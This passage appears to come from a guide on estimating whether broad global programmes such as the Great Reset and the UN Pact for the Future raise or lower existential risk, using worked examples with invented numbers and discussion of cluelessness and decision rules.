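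For existential risk, the assessor looks for the value at which the net effect is zero. Suppose the partial version of the Great Reset would lower the risk from extreme warming by 0.1 basis points, but the backlash would make people less willing to isolate in a pandemic. The invented pandemic from earlier has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming global and a 5% chance of then ending in extinction. If the backlash raised the chance of becoming global from 20% to 20.2%, it would add 0.1 basis points of risk and cancel the benefit.

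An increase of 0.2 percentage points is too small for anyone to rule out confidently, so we still don't know whether the initiative would raise or lower the risk overall. But the question is now much narrower. Researchers could ask how many people refused to isolate or take a vaccine because of the conspiracy theory, and epidemiologists could estimate how much those refusals would affect an outbreak.

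The break-even point depends on every other figure in the calculation. If ending the subsidy lowered risk by only 0.01 basis points, an increase from 20% to 20.02% would cancel it. With two unknown quantities, many combinations break even, and an assessor who picks the least alarming one can make almost any programme seem safe. It is therefore worth recalculating the break-even point with the highest and lowest defensible values of the other figures. If the unknown quantity stays on the same side of the break-even point every time, the assessor can report whether the programme raises or lowers risk without claiming to know by how much. Otherwise, the range of break-even points is a more useful result than a net effect in basis points.

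## Calculating the expected effect and testing its sign

Break-even analysis is useful when one or two figures are missing. An assessor who has a figure for every important effect can go further and add up the versions, weighting each by its probability:

expected effect = sum over all versions of P(version) × (risk removed − risk added)

Both kinds of risk are measured in basis points over the same period and against the baseline, so a reform that governments would have adopted anyway counts as removing no risk. A positive expected effect means that existential risk falls. The net effect has the opposite sign, so an expected effect of +2 basis points is a net effect of −2.

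### The Great Reset with invented numbers

There is too little evidence on the Great Reset for a real estimate, mainly because nobody can bound its harms. The figures below are invented to show how the method works. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses three versions instead of the earlier five, with new probabilities and no captured versions.

| Version | Probability | Risk removed | Risk added | Contribution to the total |
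|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.0425 |
| Partial reform | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.0560 |
| Deep reform | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | +0.0100 |
| Expected value | | 0.10 | 0.0765 | +0.0235 |

On these figures the Great Reset helps, but only just. A reduction of 0.0235 basis points is about one chance in 425,000.

If the harm from talk is 0.10 basis points instead of 0.05, the total becomes −0.019 and the initiative does net harm. The total is zero when the harm from talk is about 0.078. In the invented pandemic from earlier, harms of 0.05 and 0.10 correspond to chances of an outbreak becoming global that differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. No epidemiologist could reliably measure that difference, but it is enough to change whether the initiative does more good than harm.

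### Why the least dramatic version decides the sign

An error in the estimated harm from talk changes the total more than an equal error in the estimated benefit of deep reform, although supporters and critics both want to argue about deep reform because its effects are large. Deep reform has only a 1% chance of happening, so an error of 0.01 basis points in its benefit changes the total by 0.0001 basis points. Talk has an 85% chance, so the same error in its harm changes the total by 0.0085 basis points, 85 times as much. Talk also has no benefit in this example to offset its harm.

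A simple way to test the sign is to change one figure at a time and see how far it has to move before the total reaches zero.

| Figure | Starting value | Value at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from talk | 0.05 | 0.078 |
| Benefit of partial reform | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Probability of partial reform (the rest goes to talk) | 14% | 8.8% |
| Benefit of deep reform | 3 | 0.65 |
| Harm from deep reform | 2 | 4.35 |

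The harm from deep reform could double without changing the conclusion. But the conclusion would change if the harm from talk were about 55% higher, or if the benefit of partial reform were a third lower, and errors of that size are small for guesses of this kind. An assessor with a month should therefore study the backlash and the record of partial reforms, and leave deep reform for later.

The harm from talk also depends on how long it lasts. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, calls the duration of an effect its persistence. A law that the next government will probably repeal might reduce risk for five years, while a shield against asteroids might do so for thousands. If the backlash adds 0.01 basis points of risk a year, it adds 0.05 in total over five years and 0.10 over ten. At that rate, the Great Reset reduces risk on balance only if the backlash fades within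 about eight years.

### Effects that the versions share

The one-at-a-time test can mislead when several figures depend on the same unknown. People who hate the idea of the Great Reset will do so whether or not governments act on it, so a stronger backlash would do more harm in all three versions. If it adds 0.05 basis points of harm to each, the total falls to −0.0265 instead of −0.019.

A version's effect can also depend on whatever made that version happen. Suppose that governments are equally likely to be accountable or unaccountable to their voters. Accountable governments have a 0.5% chance of carrying out deep reform, which would lower risk by 5 basis points. Unaccountable ones have a 1.5% chance, and their version would raise risk by 3 basis points. The average probability is 1% and the average effect is a reduction of 1 basis point, just as in the original table, so multiplying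 the averages gives an expected reduction of 0.01 basis points. But deep reform is three times as likely under the governments that would misuse it, so it actually raises expected risk by 0.01 basis points. The remedy is to estimate each version's effect in the circumstances in which it would occur, rather than its effect if governments in general adopted it.

Double counting is a more common mistake. Assessors might count the benefit of ending a fuel subsidy once as "lower emissions" and again as "less extreme warming", even though the first matters only because it leads to the second. They can also easily discount twice for the risk of failure, by giving partial reform a low probability and then reducing its benefit because it might not happen.

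The baseline can cause errors in either direction. If the 0.5 basis points for partial reform is the whole effect of the policies, and governments had a 40% chance of adopting them anyway, the Great Reset's share of the benefit is only 0.3 basis points, which lowers the total to −0.0045. But if the 14% already counts only reforms that would not have happened without the programme, reducing the benefit as well would be another double discount.

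### Using ranges

Single values make the result look more certain than it is. Suppose instead that the harm from talk ranges from 0.02 to 0.15 basis points and the benefit of partial reform from 0.2 to 1.0, with every value in each range equally likely and the other figures unchanged. The average total is then about +0.008. If the two figures are independent, the total is positive for about 57% of combinations.

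If the two figures are not independent, the average stays the same but the confidence in the sign can change. For example, a more ambitious message might inspire larger reforms and also provoke a larger backlash. If the two figures always rise together, from the bottom of each range to the top, the total is always positive, between about 0.007 and 0.009. If a strong backlash instead frightens governments into weaker reforms, the total could be anything from +0.12 to −0.10. An assessor should therefore say which figures are likely to move together, as well as how wide each range is.

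The 57% is only as reliable as the ranges the assessor chose. Widening the range for the harm to 0.30 would lower the figure sharply, even with no new evidence about the Great Reset.

### What it is worth to learn more

Suppose the harm from talk is either 0.05 or 0.10 basis points, each equally likely, and that one person's decision determines whether the Great Reset happens. Launching it now is worth the average of the two totals:

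0.5 × 0.0235 + 0.5 × (−0.019) = 0.00225

This is slightly above zero, so someone who had to decide immediately should launch. Someone who could learn the true harm first would launch only if it was 0.05, and otherwise do nothing:

0.5 × 0.0235 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.01175

The value of the information is the difference, 0.0095 basis points. Learning first is worth about four times as much as the launch, because it prevents launching in the half of cases where launching does harm.

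Real research is less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, its value falls to about 0.005. If it is right less than about 55% of the time, it is worth nothing, because launching would be the best decision regardless of what it found. Research is also worthless if its answer can't change the decision. For example, if the harm from talk is fixed at 0.05, the total is positive whether deep reform would remove 2 or 4 basis points, so there is no value in finding out which.

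A foundation with only a 10% chance of determining whether the programme goes ahead gains a tenth as much from the study as one that is certain to decide. The research also has to come before the announcement, because the backlash can begin then. The World Economic Forum could have tested its slogan on a few focus groups in May 2020, but by November it was too late to avoid much of the harm.

It is easy to exaggerate the value of analysis. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, runs a fund that uses modelling. The fund's *Frequently asked questions* argues that when donors are allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement in how well they spend the money could justify spending a million dollars on modelling. But 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. Justifying the million dollars would take an improvement of about 0.5%, unless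 the model also influenced much more money elsewhere. An improvement of 0.5% is quite plausible, so the modelling may well be worth its cost despite the error in the arithmetic.

### Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities published a model in 2023 that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, then randomly selects whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. Repeating this 150,000 times shows the project's average effect and how often the money is wasted or does harm. Many other calculations simply reduce a project's benefit to allow for the chance of failure.

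The default values for a very large project to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and a backfire added 30% as much risk as a success removed. So the project had about a 1.9% chance of success and a 0.8% chance of backfiring. Its expected effect was about 1.65% of a full success, which is about 13% lower than the 1.89% expected if it could not backfire.

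The model assumes that 97.3% of cases have exactly zero effect. If those cases instead did harm averaging 1.7% of the benefit of a success, the expected effect of the whole project would be zero. Talk in the Great Reset raises the same problem. "No effect" may be a reasonable simplification for a technical project that few people hear about, but it is a poor one for a programme launched by a prince and the heads of the UN and the IMF.

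In the discussion of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, its developers told users to put "very little trust" in these defaults. They had intended the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not get agreement on the values and decided to distance themselves from them. A user replied that many people would adopt the defaults anyway, which seems right. When someone cites an invented number from a published tool, readers can easily mistake it for a fact.

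The model draws each input independently, but Rethink Priorities also warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread through space quickly, their expected value might be "massively negative", because backfires would tend to happen when there was most to lose. This problem affects estimates of the value of the future more than estimates in basis points, but deep reform by unaccountable governments raises the same kind of problem.

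Simulation can get the sign wrong by chance. When users allowed for a very long future, the estimated value of work on existential risk switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next, and stabilized only after billions. If individual results vary by 10,000 times the true average, for example, the average of 150,000 results has an error about 26 times the true average, so its sign is almost random. With 10 billion results, the error shrinks to a tenth of the true average. An assessor who uses simulation should run it several times and check that the sign stays the same. An assessor with only three versions and a few fixed numbers can avoid the problem by using ordinary arithmetic.

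In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that relies on a newer model. It scores each option over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model assumes that a project becomes less effective as its funding grows, but does not distinguish a lower chance of success from a higher chance of backfiring. For example, one project's chance of success might fall from 20% to 10%, while another's stays at 20% but it gains a 10% chance of an equally large backfire. The two projects then have the same average effect, but only the second can make things worse.

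Attitudes to risk can change whether an initiative seems worth supporting. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a cautious project on existential risk with one that has a higher expected value but is more likely to do nothing or backfire. For people who dislike spending money on projects that cause a catastrophe or fail to prevent one, even slight risk aversion makes the riskier project worse than doing nothing. The Great Reset's total in the table is just as sensitive to risk aversion, falling to zero for anyone who counts added risk about 31% more heavily than removed risk. That extra weight is hard to justify if the aim is to make a catastrophe less likely, because a basis point of risk matters equally whether a programme adds or removes it. The weighting makes more sense for a donor who especially wants to avoid being responsible for harm.

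### Harms with extreme tails

Many effective altruists believe that the best projects do vastly more good than typical ones, so a few extreme successes account for much of the total benefit. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the reasons for believing this also suggest that the worst projects do vastly more harm than typical failures. The distribution of effects would then have heavy tails on both sides.

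One argument is that anyone who pursues a very ambitious goal might displace someone more competent who would otherwise have achieved it, in which case the harm is as large as the success would have been. Another is that a project's effect usually comes from multiplying many separate factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it helps each one, and multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a few extremely large results. A third is that before anyone has researched a project, its possible harms, like its possible benefits, range over many orders of magnitude.

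The crowding-out argument is convincing where there was a rival. It is weak for the Great Reset, because it is unclear whether anyone else was about to reorganise the world economy. The argument from multiplication supports effects of extreme size but provides little evidence about their direction. The product of positive factors is always positive, so we need a separate reason to think that some projects increase risk. These arguments do not show that the two tails are equally heavy, but the cap on benefits does create an asymmetry. If the risk without an initiative is 5%, the initiative could remove at most 500 basis points but could add up to 9,500.

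If harms are heavy-tailed, so that a few programmes do far more damage than the rest, a record of mostly helpful programmes is less reassuring. Suppose that, of 100 global programmes, 99 each lower existential risk by 0.1 basis points and one raises it by 20. Together they raise risk by about 10 basis points. Kokotajlo and Oprea use this kind of reasoning against the philosopher William MacAskill's claim that the best member of a class of projects is a good guide to the value of the class. A heavy tail of harms also means that stopping one very harmful programme can be worth more than launching many good ones.

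The calculation for the Great Reset left out such a tail when it dropped the captured versions. An earlier illustration supposed that permanent pandemic surveillance would raise existential risk by 100 basis points. If we move 0.1% of the probability from "talk" to that version, the expected reduction in risk falls from 0.0235 basis points to about −0.076, which is a net increase in risk. The sign changes when the probability of that version exceeds about 1 in 4,250.

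However, 100 basis points is probably far too high for surveillance by one government. At 1 basis point, the total would be slightly positive (+0.0045) even with the version's original probability of 2%. The table may also leave out extreme benefits, such as a meeting in Davos that starts a friendship between two officials who later prevent a nuclear war. The assessor should still write down a mechanism for each extreme version and calculate the total with and without that version. If the sign changes, the verdict depends on whether an unprecedented event has a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and forecasters have no track record of telling such probabilities apart.

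## Choosing what to do when the sign is unknown

An assessor may finish the calculation for the Great Reset without knowing whether it would lower or raise existential risk. A foundation that has been asked to pay for it still has to reply. What it should do depends on why the sign is unknown:

- The sign may be uncertain although the evidence supports a best guess. The foundation can then act on the guess, after shrinking it to allow for rough evidence.
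- Research may be able to settle the sign before the decision. It is then worth waiting if the value of the information exceeds the cost of the delay.
- There may be serious reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh, and no study that would help in time. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

Adding a small, certain benefit to a programme can help distinguish evenly balanced arguments from cluelessness. Suppose the programme also paid for a store of masks that was certain to lower existential risk by a tiny amount. Someone who thought the arguments were exactly balanced should now favour the programme. If they still have no idea whether it would raise or lower the risk overall, they lacked a way to weigh the arguments in the first place.

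### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness seems at first to affect every decision. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they have. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the help, and much of it will matter more than whether the old lady crossed safely.

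These effects do not reliably cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and this distance grows with the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than walking on.

But the expected value of helping doesn't change. We have no more reason to think that helping will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that walking on will, so the two possibilities get the same probability and cancel out. This is simple cluelessness. Treating it as harmless relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours neither. Critics object that the probabilities can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red could be 1 in 2 (red or not red) or 1 in 10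 (one of ten colours). Greaves argues that indifference is much less problematic than critics suppose.

Complex cluelessness arises when the specific reasons on each side do not mirror each other. The Great Reset might lead a government to end a fuel subsidy, and it might also make people less willing to isolate in a pandemic. These effects have different mechanisms and different evidence, so an assessor can't assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The dispute matters little for judging initiatives, since there will be specific reasons on both sides for any programme large enough to need an assessment.

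### Probabilities without a single value

Some philosophers represent complex cluelessness with a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose that a programme would lower existential risk by 4 basis points if governments stay accountable to their voters, and raise it by 2 if they do not. (The figures are invented.) If p is the probability that they stay accountable,

expected reduction = 4p − 2(1 − p)

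| p | Expected reduction in basis points |
|---|---|
| 20% | −0.8 |
| 30% | −0.2 |
| 40% | +0.4 |
| 60% | +1.6 |

If the evidence allows any value of p from 20% to 60%, the expected reduction ranges from −0.8 to +1.6. An assessor could pick the midpoint, 40%, and support the programme, but if they have no better reason for 40% than for 30%, the sign of their estimate depends on an arbitrary choice. Averaging over the range as if every value were equally likely also relies on an assumption that has no evidence behind it.

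The usual decision rule for such cases is the maximality rule, by which one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every probability function in the set. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen uses this rule to argue that many priorities effective altruists have proposed are in tension with reasonable assumptions about how to act under deep uncertainty.

In the example, neither adopting the programme nor rejecting it is better. Adding a component certain to remove 0.1 basis points of risk moves the range to between −0.7 and +1.7, which still spans zero. However, the programme is better with the component than without it under every value of p. An assessor can therefore know that an amendment helps without knowing whether the programme does.

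### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the range spans zero for any pair of options, once we allow for what nobody has thought of. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who want to do good impartially have to compare the total consequences of their options.
2. They have never thought of many of those consequences, and understand the rest only in coarse categories. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a future in which the AI leaves humans nothing and one in which it gives them 1% of the reachable universe.
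3. The missing details could reverse the verdict. Campaigning for the welfare of digital minds looks good until someone points out that it might help a hostile AI to win sympathy and take over.
4. Nobody can weigh the missing possibilities precisely. The ones people have noticed may be a biased sample, because people who like to act notice reasons for acting and cautious people notice dangers. The overall direction of the bias is unknown.
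5. Expected value should therefore be a range, and in practice a very wide one.
6. One option is better only if it wins across the whole range. Neither does, so impartial concern for consequences favours neither.

Inaction is one of the options that nobody can rank, so the argument is not a reason to do nothing. Other reasons, such as honesty or fairness, can still determine which option to choose.

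DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful goals. The estimated effect on the chance of a permanent AI takeover ranges from a reduction of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1. The increase is possible because control measures might make companies complacent. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up and says this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. This is a fair challenge to anyone who offers a precise figure. But invented ranges can't show that the real ones include both benefit and harm, so the argument depends on how convincing steps 3 and 4 are in each case.

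The argument also addresses a more demanding standard than lowering existential risk. DiGiovanni distinguishes outcome robustness, which means that the intended change would be good, from implementation robustness, which means that the action would bring the change about without side effects that outweigh it. An assessor whose standard is lower existential risk over a fixed period needs only implementation robustness, and doesn't have to work out, for instance, whether human settlement of space would be good for the universe. But the Great Reset's sign is still in doubt, because it is unclear whether the initiative would lower existential risk without side effects that outweigh the reduction.

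### Replies

The Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 essay competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000. The entries had not significantly changed their minds. All three had previously written in support of cluelessness, so their verdict is weak evidence that the critiques fail.

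An older reply is that rational people should have sharp probabilities. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for this in 2010 with a pair of bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5, yet someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% may turn down each bet when it is offered and so miss the $5. A defender of imprecise probabilities can answer that this person should compare whole plans, because taking both bets beats taking neither under every probability. *Should you go with your best guess?* finds the arguments for definite beliefs uncompelling in general. Even if Elga is right that an assessor needs a sharp probability, two assessors with probabilities of 30% and 40% would still disagree about the sign in the example.

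Others defend acting on one's best guess by pointing out that everyone does it. People eat sandwiches without considering every way a sandwich could kill them, and political forecasters do better than chance without listing every possible outcome. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares cluelessness with radical scepticism, which would leave people with almost no beliefs if they took it seriously.

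DiGiovanni's side replies that the difference is one of degree. Any reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same verdict on the sandwich, but not on a campaign for digital minds. This seems to be the right test, though it suggests that "any pair of options" is too sweeping when the standard is existential risk over 30 years. A telescope survey for asteroids probably passes the test. The Great Reset fails it, because its estimated effect on risk changed sign when the assumed harm from talk went from 0.05 to 0.10 basis points.

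In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities and argues that they still rule out some options. Suppose programme A would lower risk by 10 basis points if some claim is true, and programme B would do so if it is false. Programme C would lower risk by 0.1 basis points either way. If the probability of the claim could be anything from 0.5% to 99.5%, neither A nor B beats C under every probability. But choosing between A and B by coin toss gives an expected reduction of 5 basis points whatever the probability, which beats C. A foundation could get the same expected reduction by splitting its money between A and B, if half the money bought half the benefit.

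Thornley would exclude options like C, which are not the best under any probability in the set, and choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one probability. According to *Results*, one judge thought that meeting this last condition was a very weak reason to choose an option, because the same option can be terrible under another probability.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that the maximality rule lets a single probability outweigh all the others that disagree with it. One of Vinding's suggestions is to divide the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The programme in the example has a midpoint of 0.4 and a half-width of 1.2, and doing nothing is fixed at zero, so the programme scores +0.33. At a score of 1, the ranges would no longer overlap.

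This graded comparison uses more of the evidence, but its result depends heavily on the endpoints of the range. If the lowest defensible value of p were 5% instead of 20%, the midpoint would be slightly negative. Clifton also objected that adding the same background consequences to both options could reverse their ranking.

### Learning from past errors

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats some unawareness as unfinished thinking. People often have the relevant facts but have not yet put them together. If so, the history of their own changes of mind can tell them how likely another reversal is:

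P(the sign flips) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R)

Here v is the current estimate and R is the expected sum of the squares of all future revisions. Suppose the current estimate is a reduction of 0.5 basis points. If the square root of R is 0.25 basis points, the chance of the sign reversing is at most 20%. If it is 1 basis point, the limit is 80%, which offers little reassurance. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar idea, searching for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing.

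The formula assumes that the assessor can't predict the direction of the next revision. If past estimates have usually been too high or too low, the assessor should correct for that at once. For example, if estimates of similar programmes have usually fallen by half on review, the assessor should halve the new estimate.

West's approach works best if people think of the most important considerations first, so that later revisions get smaller. That is plausible for a narrow project that many people have examined, but much less so for a new global programme, and West accepts that the limit may not be small. DiGiovanni draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same kind of history, taking past reversals as evidence of more to come. The two views are compatible, since a long record of reversals implies a large R. The formula also covers only further thought about known facts, not the effect of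 missing evidence.

### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

Bracketing is a way to decide without weighing every consequence. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common-sense idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they have some idea about and set aside those about which they are clueless. For example, someone judging a clinic would count the particular patients it will save and set aside its effect on people in a thousand years, which could be good or bad.

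Bracketing has two versions. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains that the bottom-up version removes each person for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, the comparison is determinate. Unlike the top-down version, the bottom-up version can recommend an option that turns out worse whatever happens.

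The main objection is that both versions can rank options in a circle. Suppose an assessor is comparing programmes A, B and C, which affect three countries.

| Country | What the assessor knows | What the assessor is clueless about |
|---|---|---|
| First | A is slightly better than B | How C compares with either |
| Second | B is slightly better than C | How A compares with either |
| Third | C is slightly better than A | How B compares with either |

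When comparing A with B, the assessor can use only the first country, so A ranks above B. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C, and C above A. Someone who followed these rankings might pay a small fee for each switch and end up with the programme they started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of extending bracketing to a series of choices avoids such losses, but the rankings are still circular.

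Bracketing also changes the question. If the assessor is clueless about the effect on existential risk, bracketing means setting that effect aside and judging the programme on more predictable results, such as jobs or health. That may be a sensible way for a government to decide on the Great Reset, but the assessor still won't know whether the programme makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Practical choices

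Few people who have to respond to a global programme must accept or reject the whole of it.

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support one component | It has a clear mechanism and can go ahead alone | Pay for early detection of outbreaks without endorsing the Great Reset |
| Ask for amendments | The text is still open, and the change helps in every version | Require AI companies to publish their auditors' findings |
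| Make support conditional | The organisers need the supporter, and outsiders can check the condition | Join once ten governments have each named a subsidy they will end |
| Prefer reversible steps | Harm builds up slowly, and somebody outside the programme can stop it | Let surveillance powers lapse after two years unless parliament renews them |
| Run a pilot | The doubt concerns an early link that a small trial can test | Try a new disease-reporting system in two countries |
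| Pay for research | The answer could change the decision and will arrive in time | Measure whether the backlash made people less willing to isolate |
| Abstain | The supporter would add little except a name | Decline to speak at a launch event |
| Oppose | Evidence points to a net increase in risk | Campaign against permanent pandemic surveillance |

When an assessor can't determine the overall sign, amendments and single components are often the best choices because they require a much easier comparison. An amendment can have side effects. For example, a demand for published audits might lead companies to choose more lenient auditors. But these effects are usually fewer and easier to trace than those of the whole programme.

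Scheduling a review can make a programme worth starting even if it would otherwise raise existential risk on average. Suppose a 20-year programme is equally likely to lower the risk by 2 basis points or raise it by 3, for an average increase of 0.5 basis points. If a review after two years would always detect the harmful case and end the programme, the increase in that case would be only 0.3 basis points, and the programme would lower risk by 0.85 on average. If the review detected harm only half the time, the average reduction would be about 0.18.

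This calculation assumes that the harm accumulates evenly and stops when the programme does. The harm from training people to engineer pathogens can continue after the programme ends, because they keep the knowledge. A pilot would not make such training safe. An expiry date is usually better than a review date, because officials can ignore a critical review, but supporters of an expired programme need a new decision to continue it.

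Conditions for supporting a programme need to be as precise as the programme itself should be. A condition such as "We will support this if it is inclusive" gives the organisers nothing definite to do. The supporter also has to be willing to withdraw if the conditions aren't met, which is hard after a public launch.

Opposing the programme needs as much justification as supporting it. If the sign is unknown, stopping the programme might also do harm, and a public fight may create the backlash the assessor feared. Abstaining makes more sense for someone who doesn't know the sign, especially if they have a better use for their time and money.

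### When many people can act alone

In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic judge decides for everyone. The curse affects funders as well as founders. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose that a programme would raise existential risk by 1 basis point, and that each judge's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 basis point. A single judge has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the programme helps. With ten judges, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 82%. If six of the ten had to vote for the programme, the chance of a launch would fall to about 0.2%.

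Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of a group share their evidence before anyone acts, and that they defer to the group's judgement if they still disagree. Someone who can't consult the others can consider that, if they were the only one willing to go ahead, their estimate of the initiative's value would usually be too high. This reasoning is weaker if the others declined for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of money, or if they all relied on the same mistaken report.

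The curse works in reverse when any member can block an action. If the programme would lower risk by 1 basis point, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of the same ten judges would wrongly veto it. Caution about acting alone is therefore a reason to let groups decide, but not to require everyone to agree.

### The cost of always waiting

Delaying the disease-detection network from the earlier example by three years to study it would give up 0.6 basis points of risk reduction, so the study has to improve the decision enough to reduce risk by more than that. Delay can also remove options, because drafters rarely accept amendments after leaders have signed.

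Someone who waits until the sign is clear may never learn enough to act. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an essay written by Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, tests this with simulated agents. In each of 500 rounds, an agent could try one of ten projects of unknown value or choose a safe option worth zero. One agent had a set of probabilities and tried a project only if it looked good under all of them. It never tried one in 300 runs, so it learned and earned nothing. Another agent with the same set picked at random among the options it could not rule out. It earned about 670 on average, close to the 661 earned by an agent with precise probabilities.

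The result depends on feedback. In a second simulation, where the agent made one decision and could not observe the consequences, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. In a third model, an agent chose between staying with a familiar activity and trying an unfamiliar one that might be twice as good. If the unfamiliar activity turned out badly, the agent lost the value of 50 ordinary rounds and went back. Over 10 rounds, exploring was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 84%, but over 500 rounds a 9% chance was enough.

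In a comment on the essay, DiGiovanni objected that the argument for cluelessness never favoured inaction, and that nobody knows how many rounds humanity has. Exploring may also reveal only a small share of the considerations that could reverse the verdict. A further problem for existential risk is that the model lets the agent recover from a bad experiment. A government can try a new system for reporting diseases and abandon it if it fails, but it cannot learn this way from an experiment that ends in an existential catastrophe. The case for exploring therefore covers only steps whose worst outcome people could recover from.

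## A full assessment of the UN Pact for the Future

Most of what governments promised in the UN's Pact for the Future is easy to recover from if it goes badly, because it consists of meetings, reports and studies. World leaders adopted the Pact in September 2024 with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. It is about as broad as the Great Reset, but it has an operative text and mentions existential risk directly. The first page of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make".

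### What governments promised

That warning does not oblige anyone to do anything. The promises are in the Pact's 56 numbered actions and the two annexes. The United Nations' *About the Pact* counts 363 commitments, of which 261 are for member states. Many begin firmly, with "We will" or "We decide to", but continue with a verb that a government can satisfy without changing its policy. These are the passages that matter most for existential risk:

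| Subject | Operative words | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (Action 25) | "Recommit to the goal of the total elimination" | No cuts, dates or inspections |
| Biological weapons (Action 26) | "Identify, examine and develop effective measures" | Nothing definite, though the measures may be legally binding |
| Autonomous weapons (Action 27) | "Advance with urgency discussions" | An aim to agree on an instrument, which need not be a treaty |
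| Military AI (Action 27) | "Continue to assess" the risks | Nothing |
| Global emergencies (Action 54) | "Consider approaches", "within existing authorities" | A request to the Secretary-General, with no new powers |
| Civilian AI (Digital Compact) | "Establish" a scientific panel and "initiate" a dialogue | Two new institutions |
| Future generations (Declaration) | "Take note of" a proposed envoy | A review meeting, but no promise to appoint the envoy |

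Governments also promised to "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war", which is much stronger, but they did not name any steps. The promise on AI institutions is the easiest to check because outsiders can see whether a panel exists.

Official summaries can make the Pact look firmer than it is. *About the Pact* lists a commitment to explore a global minimum tax on very rich people, but in the Pact itself, governments agreed only to "explore options for international cooperation" on taxing them, with no mention of a minimum.

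### What had happened by late 2026

The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, tracks the Pact's progress. Its *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) assessed 452 indicators for 40 of the 56 actions. It found substantive progress on 132, minimal progress on 120, no progress on 136 and regression on 64. The report stresses that more than half of the indicators show some progress, but 44% showed no progress or regressed.

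These figures show what changed after the Pact, but they don't establish that the Pact caused it. For example, Ponzio and colleagues record substantive progress because the International Court of Justice issued two major advisory opinions in 2025. The General Assembly had requested one of them, on climate change, in March 2023, a year and a half before the Pact. They also record no progress on the number of nuclear weapons in the world, which rose from 12,121 in 2024 to 12,241 in January 2025. Regression seems a more accurate grade, but the second count came only about four months after the Pact, so it is almost useless as evidence of the Pact's effect.

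The UN has been quick to create institutions. The Secretary-General chairs a steering committee for the Pact, with six working groups and two task teams. The UN has also set up an expert group on measures of progress other than GDP, and an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Governments will review the Digital Compact in 2027, and the Pact and the Declaration in 2028.

Funding is the larger problem. Ponzio and colleagues report UN deficits of roughly 20% in both 2024 and 2025, which led the UN to cut nearly a fifth of the Secretariat's workforce. Foreign aid from rich countries fell by 23.1% between 2024 and 2025. The United States cut its contributions to the UN from about $17 billion a year to $2 billion, and in January 2026 it withdrew from 66 international organisations. There is little reason to think the Pact caused any of this, so an assessor should include the cuts in the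 baseline. They still make governments and UN agencies less likely to carry out the Pact's more expensive promises.

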